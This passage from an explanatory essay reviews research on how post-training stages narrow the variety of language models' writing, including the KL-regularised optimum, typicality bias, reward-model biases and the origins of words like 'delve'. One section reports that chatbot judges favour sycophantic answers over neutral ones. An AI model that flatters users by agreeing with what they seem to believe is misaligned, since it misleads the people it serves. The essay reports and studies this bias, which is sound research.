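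They measured topic movement, emotion and style in the continuations. For topic movement, they turned each sentence into an embedding and measured the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean to measure unevenness, which is high if a story lingers on a subject and then jumps, and low if every step is about the same size. For emotion, they used a classifier to label each sentence. For style, they used embeddings trained to reflect how a text is written regardless of its subject, and measured how far the model's stories were from the human ones and how much the model's stories differed from each other.

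The first row of the table gives Parikh's scores for comparison. The other rows are Li and colleagues' results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of one-word answers, in bits | – | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
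| Variation in style across stories (people = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

RLVR changes very little on any of these measures, and the split between SFT and DPO depends on the measure. SFT accounts for 92% of the total fall in surprisal. For topic changes, the two stages have equal effects, and the base model was already somewhat more even than the human authors. In the last row, the base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, so most of the variety that SFT removed was beyond what people show. SFT left the model a little below the human level, and DPO then removed about 40% of the remaining variety.

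The emotional content changed in a similar way. The classifier labelled about 20% of the sentences by *New Yorker* authors as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Neutral sentences made up 29% of the human text, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's. The base model was far more melodramatic than the authors, and post-training overcorrected. Detectors may classify a base model's writing as human, but its fiction isn't representative of human fiction.

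By the end of post-training, the model wrote in almost the same style whichever kind of story it was continuing. The largest distance in style between any two of the human collections was 0.61, but between the final model's continuations of them it was only 0.01. The continuations of *New Yorker* stories differed most in style from the originals, because the model's style was closer to that of the amateur and workshop stories. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed these changes.

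Differences in the prompts also affect these figures. Li and colleagues gave the base model the raw story and the other three checkpoints an instruction in a chat template, and they warn that the change from base to SFT combines the effects of format and training. The format stays the same from SFT onwards, so the narrowing of style at DPO is better evidence of a training effect than the change at SFT, even where the change at SFT is larger.

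Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that a checkpoint wrote from the same cut-off point, which is closest to what a user sees when asking a chatbot to try again. The variation in style among them was 83% of the base model's level after SFT, and between 37% and 43% after DPO and RLVR. On this measure, preference tuning caused most of the reduction, as expected from Kirk and Liu.

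### What each measure picks up

The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things. Surprisal shows how similar a model's output is to that of other models, whereas comparing repeated continuations shows how similar a model's outputs are to each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that these two kinds of similarity can move in opposite directions. They applied 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and manner to models released from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

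Their study of human judgement shows why embeddings are a poor guide to style in particular. Eight people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, which rose to 0.61 when the same embedding model compared the answers sentence by sentence. For form, the correlation was only 0.14, too low to distinguish from chance. The raters gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 a score of 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, because the answers differed in content, length and layout.

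Fortier and colleagues' finding that answers already converge after SFT is therefore mainly about content, and style could still change a lot during preference tuning. As a small example, answers from the final checkpoints in their samples used more bold type than those from the SFT checkpoints.

Qiu and colleagues also followed two post-training pipelines through their stages. They report that each model's conventions emerge during SFT and that preference tuning then reshapes some of them. Later stages generally made the models' answers more similar in meaning, while differences in structure, wording and formatting grew in some respects and shrank in others. The ways of opening and closing an answer were among the conventions that differed most between current models.

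Different training recipes may also have different effects. Qiu and colleagues cite Karouzos and colleagues (2026), who found that the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training data and the pipeline. The reversal in Tülu's surprisal after SFT fits this finding, as does the difference between two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census that derive from the same V3 base. V3-0324 had a surprisal of 1.61 bits and gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, which went through further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, had a surprisal of 3.23 bits and gave the same answer all eight times in only seven categories.

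### What the base model already contains

A model may have learned its most common answers before SFT, with SFT only making it more likely to give them. A large change at SFT therefore does not show that the SFT examples taught the model those answers. Part of the fall in surprisal certainly occurs because SFT teaches a model to answer the request at all.

Parikh got around this problem by reading the probabilities directly instead of asking the model to answer. For each category, Parikh took the six or so most common answers in the census and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. That answer was the overall favourite in the census in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT strengthened the existing preference, raising the favourite's share of the probability given to these few answers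 from 44% to 58%.

Fortier and colleagues tested the same idea by intervening in the training data. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects to teach the format. They then prompted the model for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, 100 times for each subject. For every subject except hope, one metaphor was clearly the most common, although none of these metaphors had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

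Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each of the five subjects. The model used the added comparison in 48% to 92% of its answers when it was the one the model already favoured, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common. The researchers also tried food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. The model didn't adopt these, and it still wrote about a river in 48% of its answers about time.

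Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up shows that this is too strong, because the model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the training data. Real SFT datasets are far larger and more repetitive. In a set of two million answers, a turn of phrase that occurs in one answer in a hundred appears 20,000 times. The first experiment shows that a model doesn't pick up a single odd example, but it leaves open whether SFT can teach the habits that make up the default style.

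The researchers also narrowed base models' answers without any training. Given a plain sentence to complete, the Llama base model offered varied metaphors for time, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. With the same addition, the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers, respectively. This is further evidence that the form of the prompt accounts for some of the gap between base and post-trained models.

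Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare post-training to crystal growth and give a more exact account of what SFT and DPO might each do. On the tasks they studied, which call for a random choice, a base model's answers vary greatly with the preceding text. After SFT, the model behaves in nearly the same way whatever the wording, closely matching one of the patterns that the base model already produced. DPO then concentrates the probability on some of the peaks within that pattern. On this account, SFT selects one of the base model's habits and preference tuning exaggerates it.

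This fits the table of checkpoints fairly well, which shows a large step at SFT and further narrowing at DPO. It also fits Fortier and colleagues' observation that the favourite metaphor for a subject sometimes differed between the Llama base model, their own fine-tuned version and Meta's assistant. A base model may have several likely metaphors for a subject, and the training data could determine which becomes the favourite.

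Some habits, however, seem to arrive with SFT. When asked to pick a word, the 105 models in Parikh's census answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave that answer in 199 tries. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. Parikh searched the SFT data and found the word in 395 of 2.15 million examples. In the examples that teach the model to use software tools, an invented random-word generator returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This evidence is only correlational, and the two smaller models Parikh tested did not give the answer at any stage.

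A base model's habits may not come from human writing, because developers also include model-written text and instruction examples in its training data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge than the other base models because it was trained on more instruction examples. Similarly, if Olmo 3 picked up a habit from GPT-4.1's text in its SFT data, the habit would appear in Olmo's checkpoints as an effect of SFT, even if GPT-4.1 had acquired it in preference tuning.

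## How optimising a reward narrows what a model writes

Training a model to score well on a reward favours some answers over others, so we should expect some loss of variety. But preference tuning also penalises the model for moving away from how it behaved before tuning, which should preserve variety. A short calculation shows how much variety would remain if training worked perfectly.

### The objective and its optimum

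Take a single prompt, and let y stand for one complete answer to it. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, usually the checkpoint after SFT. It gives the answer y with probability π_ref(y), while the model in training gives it with probability π(y). RLHF tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and E_π is the average over the answers that the model in training writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ:

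KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The divergence is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives each half the time, and the first scores 0.2 higher than the second. If the model in training gives the first answer 90% of the time, its average reward rises by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Its divergence from the reference model is then about 0.37, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.037, which is less than the gain in reward. Going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.02 to the reward but another 0.032 to the penalty, so the reward minus the penalty falls.

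The best compromise for any number of answers is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal model thus starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. In the example, it gives the first answer 88% of the time.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) has a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. When we substitute this into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

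J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model can score as high. Skobelev and colleagues note that the result also applies to DPO, which fits a model of the same form. They add that collecting more preference data doesn't remove this source of narrowing, because it is part of the objective.

To compare two answers, we divide one probability by the other, and Z cancels:

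π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, only the exponential factor remains. The table shows the resulting odds in favour of the better-scoring answer.

| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 490 million to 1 |
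| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 |

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### A target with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in common settings, a model would concentrate on one kind of answer even if training reached the optimum exactly. This follows from the ratio formula. Mode collapse can therefore occur without the training faults people often blame for it, such as too little exploration of alternative answers.

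A weak penalty turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reward models rarely give two texts exactly the same score. If two openings of a story score 0.81 and 0.80, which most readers would call a tie, the first becomes 22,000 times as likely as the second at this β.

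When two answers earn equal rewards, as any two correct answers do under RLVR, the exponential factor is 1, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model solves a problem by one method 99 times as often as by another, so does the optimal model. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change this ratio.

A rare answer can become as likely as a more common one only if its reward is higher by β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. For an answer that starts out 100 times less likely, the difference must be 0.46 at β = 0.1.

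GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to answer with either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The optimum explains why training usually settled on 1. It doesn't explain why 2 disappeared, unless 2 was already very rare. A run that settled on 2 moved away from the optimum. Chance probably also contributes, since training reinforces whichever answer happens to come up more often early on.

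The penalty offers some protection against mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as a safeguard because the optimal model gives at least some probability to every answer the reference model can produce. This is correct, but it holds even if the probability is 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for any user ever to see that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward term itself, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

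*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that, without any penalty, a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the top-scoring answer. Some developers leave the penalty out, including the Olmo 3 team in its RLVR stage. If many correct answers then tie for the top score, the objective doesn't favour any of them over the others, and which ones the model keeps giving depends on the course of training.

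Training pushes a model in the direction the formula gives, but how far the model goes depends on the training recipe, and real models may stop well short of the optimum. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Tülu 3 8B, whose preference tuning used β = 0.1, and grouped them by the words they shared. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.46 groups on average, compared with 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 after all the later stages. This method can miss answers that express the same idea in different words, but it found far more narrowing in other models. The rate of collapse was 0.5% for the finished Tülu model, 4.0% for Zephyr, which was trained with a different DPO recipe, and 28.5% for Qwen3-14B.

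### When raters prefer the familiar

Nothing so far determines which answer the reward will favour. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting method it proposes, suggest that it is often the most conventional one. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share these tendencies, they will prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and model it as an extra term in the reward:

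r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The first term is how well the answer does its job. The second stands for familiarity, assuming that a model trained on huge amounts of text gives familiar text a higher probability. The coefficient α is the strength of the bias. The paper also includes a noise term, which is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out.

Substituting this reward into the optimum produces the factor exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The reference probability is already there once, so the exponents add up:

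π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". For answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power. Suppose a story could begin in three equally good ways, which the reference model chooses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The sixth powers are 0.015625, 0.000729 and 0.000064, and dividing each by their sum gives the last row of the table.

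| | First opening | Second opening | Third opening | Chance that two stories open alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 (exponent 2) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 (exponent 6) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.91 |

The effect resembles lowering the temperature to one sixth, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. It is built into the weights, so the model writes this way even at a temperature of 1. The first opening can dominate without being better than the others, as long as it was the likeliest to begin with.

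To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5, and used logistic regression to test how well the difference between the two answers' averages predicted which answer was rated more helpful.

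The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference multiplied the more typical answer's odds of winning by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates of α to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also tested five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. However, these pairs had no separate measure of quality, and GPT-4 did the rating in one of the datasets.

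The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity and organisation. If more probable text also tends to be clearer, some of the estimated bias is a reasonable judgement of quality.

A bigger problem is that the regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the second number is 200 times the first, so a coefficient of 0.57 in the regression corresponds to an α of only about 0.003 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, and the share of the first opening would rise from 0.5 to about 0.505. The two measures are equal only for one-token answers, and the answers in HelpSteer are longer. The data therefore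 support the direction of the effect but not an exponent as large as 6 for ordinary prose.

### Expressions that people rarely use

Sharpening makes likely answers likelier at the expense of the rest, which explains why a model concentrates on the answers it already gave most often. The measurements in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* fit this well. When models were asked to name a random colour or give a one-word metaphor for time, the answers that were common after SFT became more probable with DPO, and more probable again by the end of training.

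Models often favour answers that are not the most common words in writing. In only 14 of the 96 categories in Parikh's census was the models' most common answer also the most frequent English word among all the answers they gave. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but models named it only 4 times out of 828 when asked for a vegetable. If models chose among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Sharpening acts on the probability of an answer after a particular prompt, and a word that is rare overall can be the most likely answer to some prompts.

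Sharpening could therefore produce some tells, but there is a limit to how much more common it can make a word. Suppose people fill a gap in a sentence with "tapestry" 6% of the time and use every other word less often. A model that always chose the most common word would use "tapestry" about 17 times as often in that gap. To reach GPT-4o's 155 times the human rate this way, "tapestry" would have to fill the gap at most 0.65% of the time in human writing and still be the most common choice. Sharpening might also make sentences with such a gap more common, so this calculation doesn't rule it out, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

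Sharpening makes an expression rarer if it isn't already the most likely option. Something else then has to make it more likely than its rivals. A reward for the expression itself could do this, for example if raters like ornate prose, but typicality bias increases the reward advantage required. To become as likely as a rival, the expression now needs an advantage of (α + β) times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the rival was at the start. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an expression that starts out 100 times less likely needs an advantage of 2.8, six times as much as without the bias. Raters' preference for the familiar therefore can't explain why models adopt phrases that are unusual in their context.

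Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, looked for both sharpening and new habits in how models respond to requests for a random whole number. Ansari calculated the probability of every number in the range directly from the models, which avoids sampling noise. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version spread probability less evenly across the numbers. When asked for a number from 1 to 30 and made to begin its answer with the number, the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B put practically all its probability on 17, whereas its base model had spread probability almost evenly. If 17 had been 25% likelier than the next most likely number in the base model, sharpening with an exponent of 6 would have made the odds between them only about 4 to 1.

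Tuning seems to have sharpened the models' existing habit of avoiding the first and last numbers in the range. The base models gave these numbers only 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between, and the tuned models almost never gave them. Ansari concludes that tuning installed a second habit, avoiding multiples of ten. The base models gave multiples of ten at 92% to 112% of their fair share, leaving out the ends of the range, and the tuned models gave them at no more than 12%.

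That conclusion is plausible but needs some caution. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one number gives almost none to most small groups of numbers, so concentration alone could account for part of the drop. The base models' prompts also included two worked examples, while the tuned models' prompts used a chat template. Because the comparison covers all of post-training, it can't separate the effect of a reward from that of SFT.

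OLMo 3.1 32B began to favour the word "serendipity" during SFT, but preference tuning then made the word rarer. This is harder to explain by sharpening, which should have made it more common.

A more careful version of the formula may resolve this. Zhang and colleagues let one base model serve both as the measure of familiarity and as the starting point of training. In practice, preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model, and the two roles separate:

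π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Under this formula, preference tuning can make an answer less likely if SFT introduced it but the base model gives it a low probability, as happened with "serendipity". One word in one model is weak evidence, though, and many of Olmo's preference pairs just ranked a large model's answer above a small one's. The formula does show that preference tuning builds on the results of SFT, including expressions that are rare in human writing.

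### Narrowing without a reward

SFT has no reward to maximise, but it can narrow a model just as much. Making the example answers as probable as possible amounts to minimising the divergence between the examples and the model, with the roles reversed from RLHF. Lambert explains that this version penalises the model for neglecting any kind of answer in the examples, so the model tends to cover them all.

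Training a model to cover all the examples preserves variety only if the examples are varied. If 95 out of 100 example stories open with the weather, the model that fits them best will open 95% of its stories that way. All other openings must share the remaining 5%, however common they were in the base model.

Skobelev and colleagues measure sameness as the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide. They prove that this chance differs between the model and the source of its examples by at most the square root of the divergence between the two. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. A model that fits its examples closely must therefore be about as varied or repetitive as they are.

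Training on a small number of examples can also narrow a model's output somewhat. Suppose people give two answers equally often, so that two people agree half the time. One model trained on a small sample might learn shares of 70% and 30%, and another might learn the reverse. Their shares average to the correct 50%, but each model gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Skobelev and colleagues show that the model's starting point can offset or outweigh this effect, so training on too little data doesn't always reduce variety.

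Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* how much the training examples matter. They compared versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and used embeddings to measure how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in content. In SFT, the Think version trained on about 2.3 million answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and trained on another 2.2 million examples from more varied sources.

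| | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. SFT on the answers of two models removed most of that variety, leaving little for preference tuning (DPO) to remove. The Instruct version regained some variety when trained on the broader examples, then lost most of that gain during DPO. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Reasoning before answering doesn't explain the Think version's loss, since its answers were about equally uniform without that step.

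RL-Zero is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On creative writing, they kept about all of the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The Think and Instruct versions won more than 97% of such comparisons but had 63% less variety. Karouzos and colleagues point out that RL-Zero had no reward for creative writing. The ratio formula predicts the same outcome, because a reward that scores all stories the same leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

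## What raters and reward models favour, and how a habit spreads

The effect of preference tuning on a model's prose depends on which features earn high scores. Typicality bias would favour conventional prose, but it can't easily explain "delve", lighthouse keepers or goblins. Researchers have looked for the origin of such habits in reward models, raters' choices and the training data.

### What reward models score highly

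In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour five features common in model-written text: length, structure (lists instead of paragraphs), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

The team used counterfactual pairs for this test, which are two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature. If they had compared ordinary answers, a long answer might have won by being better informed. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewritten versions formed the pair, so any side effects of rewriting would be in both. In one example, the plain version says that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure,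 while the jargon version says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team compared these verdicts with those of four open reward models and three chatbots acting as judges, all from 2025 or earlier. Across the five features, the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

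On structure, by contrast, the reward models and people mostly agreed. The reward models chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, people liked lists almost as much, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did, but the chatbots chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers now often use chatbots as raters, so this kind of bias can enter preference data even if no person shares it.

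The four reward models had all learned from the same public collection of comparisons, Skywork, so the team examined 2,500 of its examples. When only one of two answers had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have come with better information in those answers, and the choice a reward model learns from doesn't directly show which of the two the rater liked. On the counterfactual pairs, where the information stays the same, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the reward models' (+0.36).

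The team also changed the data, which gives stronger evidence than the imbalance alone that the data caused the bias. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four or five points for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not overvalued. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the corrected rewards to see whether it wrote with less jargon.

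### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024. They discarded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts. This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores". "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

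These words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so the model probably wasn't just repeating the frequencies in its pretraining data. Juzek and Ward suspected that raters had favoured the words. They asked 201 people in India to choose between versions of an abstract with and without them, and found no significant preference overall. The participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward called the experiment inconclusive, and partly blamed their method of forcing the words into abstracts where they didn't belong.

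Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these significantly more often than the human authors did.

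They then had the tuned model write hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. For 30 of these sets, they paired an abstract containing many of the overused words with one of similar length containing few. They left out any abstract with the 21 notorious words, so this experiment doesn't test "delve". Because companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400 people from there, nine tenths of them in Africa. Juzek and Ward discarded nearly half of the possible ratings, mostly because participants had failed attention checks or answered too fast to have read the texts.

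In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test found this significant, but it assumes that all the ratings are independent, and each person gave up to 20. The authors also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same estimate, but they tested it against zero instead of 50%. The standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce. Raters also seemed to dislike "nuanced", because in pairs where it appeared they chose the abstract with more overused words only 46.6% of the time.

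If the preference is real, it could still have a large effect despite its small size. Reward models usually treat the difference between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer, which here is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. By the ratio formula for preference tuning, that difference would multiply the odds in favour of the preferred abstract by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. The effect on any one word would be smaller, because the two abstracts differ in many words.

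Juzek and Ward conclude only that learning from human feedback could be a primary source of the overuse. They leave open whether the raters' age, their dialect or the task itself is responsible. A hurried rater skimming an unfamiliar text might well take certain words as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward also assume that SFT doesn't contribute to the overuse, which is doubtful, since OLMo 3.1 32B began overusing "serendipity" during SFT.

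Researchers have studied whole constructions less than words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the "not X but Y" pattern, in which a writer offers one description and then replaces it with another. It names RLHF as the main likely source, followed by advertising copy and motivational posts on the web. It presents this attribution as an inference, because it extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's work on words and its own measurements don't include a base model.

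### Does the vocabulary come from African English?

In 2024, Alex Hern of *The Guardian* proposed a popular explanation for ChatGPT's use of "delve", which *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Willison, 2024) summarises. In this account, companies such as OpenAI hire raters in countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian writing differs slightly in vocabulary from British or American writing, and the raters may have passed that vocabulary on to ChatGPT.

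The word counts give this little support. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, looked up "delve into" in a large collection of web news. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Juzek and Ward (2024) checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety in which their 21 words were especially common. But Hern wrote about business English, which news doesn't represent well. Most of the samples in the International Corpus have only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delve" may occur only a handful of times in each.

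*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) uses a natural experiment. Scale AI, which supplies raters to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between Meta's releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi compared the word pairs in each model's answers with those in Nigerian and American texts. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. The post-trained Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to.

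This is the best evidence that raters' English affects a model, but it has several weaknesses. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers, and Meta may have changed many other parts of its post-training between the two releases. The Nigerian and American texts also differ in genre, so some of the apparent shift may be a shift in formality. The counts for "delve" are tiny and don't fit the theory well. Word pairs with "delve" were about four times as frequent in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones, but there were only five of them. After post-training, Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian raters, used the word more often than Llama 2.

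*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted regional spellings and words in 21 public post-training datasets and found that about 76% were American, and about 80% in preference data. This finding doesn't rule out a Nigerian influence, because a rater in Lagos can prefer an answer for its vocabulary regardless of its spelling.

Raters may therefore have made some models more formal, but there is no good evidence that the models' use of "delve" came from Africa. The claim can also harm people. When the investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. Ugwuanyi quotes several who feared that teachers abroad would accuse African students of cheating.

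### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace the recurring names and settings in model-written fiction to particular training data. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for a story, without giving a topic, and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

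The researchers then counted the same words in contemporary novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the family that includes the Allen Institute's model. The table shows how often three of the eleven words occur per million words.

| Word | Model-written stories | Published novels | Fiction in the web data | Stories in the post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
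| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The post-training stories match the models' own stories most closely, but they contain "Elias" only about a fiftieth as often. Fewer than 4% of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. The proportion rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small preference datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful training algorithms.

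The rising proportions fit this conclusion but don't establish it. In absolute numbers, the SFT data has more stories with these words than the DPO data, 2,092 against 548. For DPO, the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mentioned Elias as often, DPO would not have particularly favoured the name. A large Qwen model also wrote many of the preferred answers for Olmo 3, so the habit may have come from that model rather than from a rater's taste.

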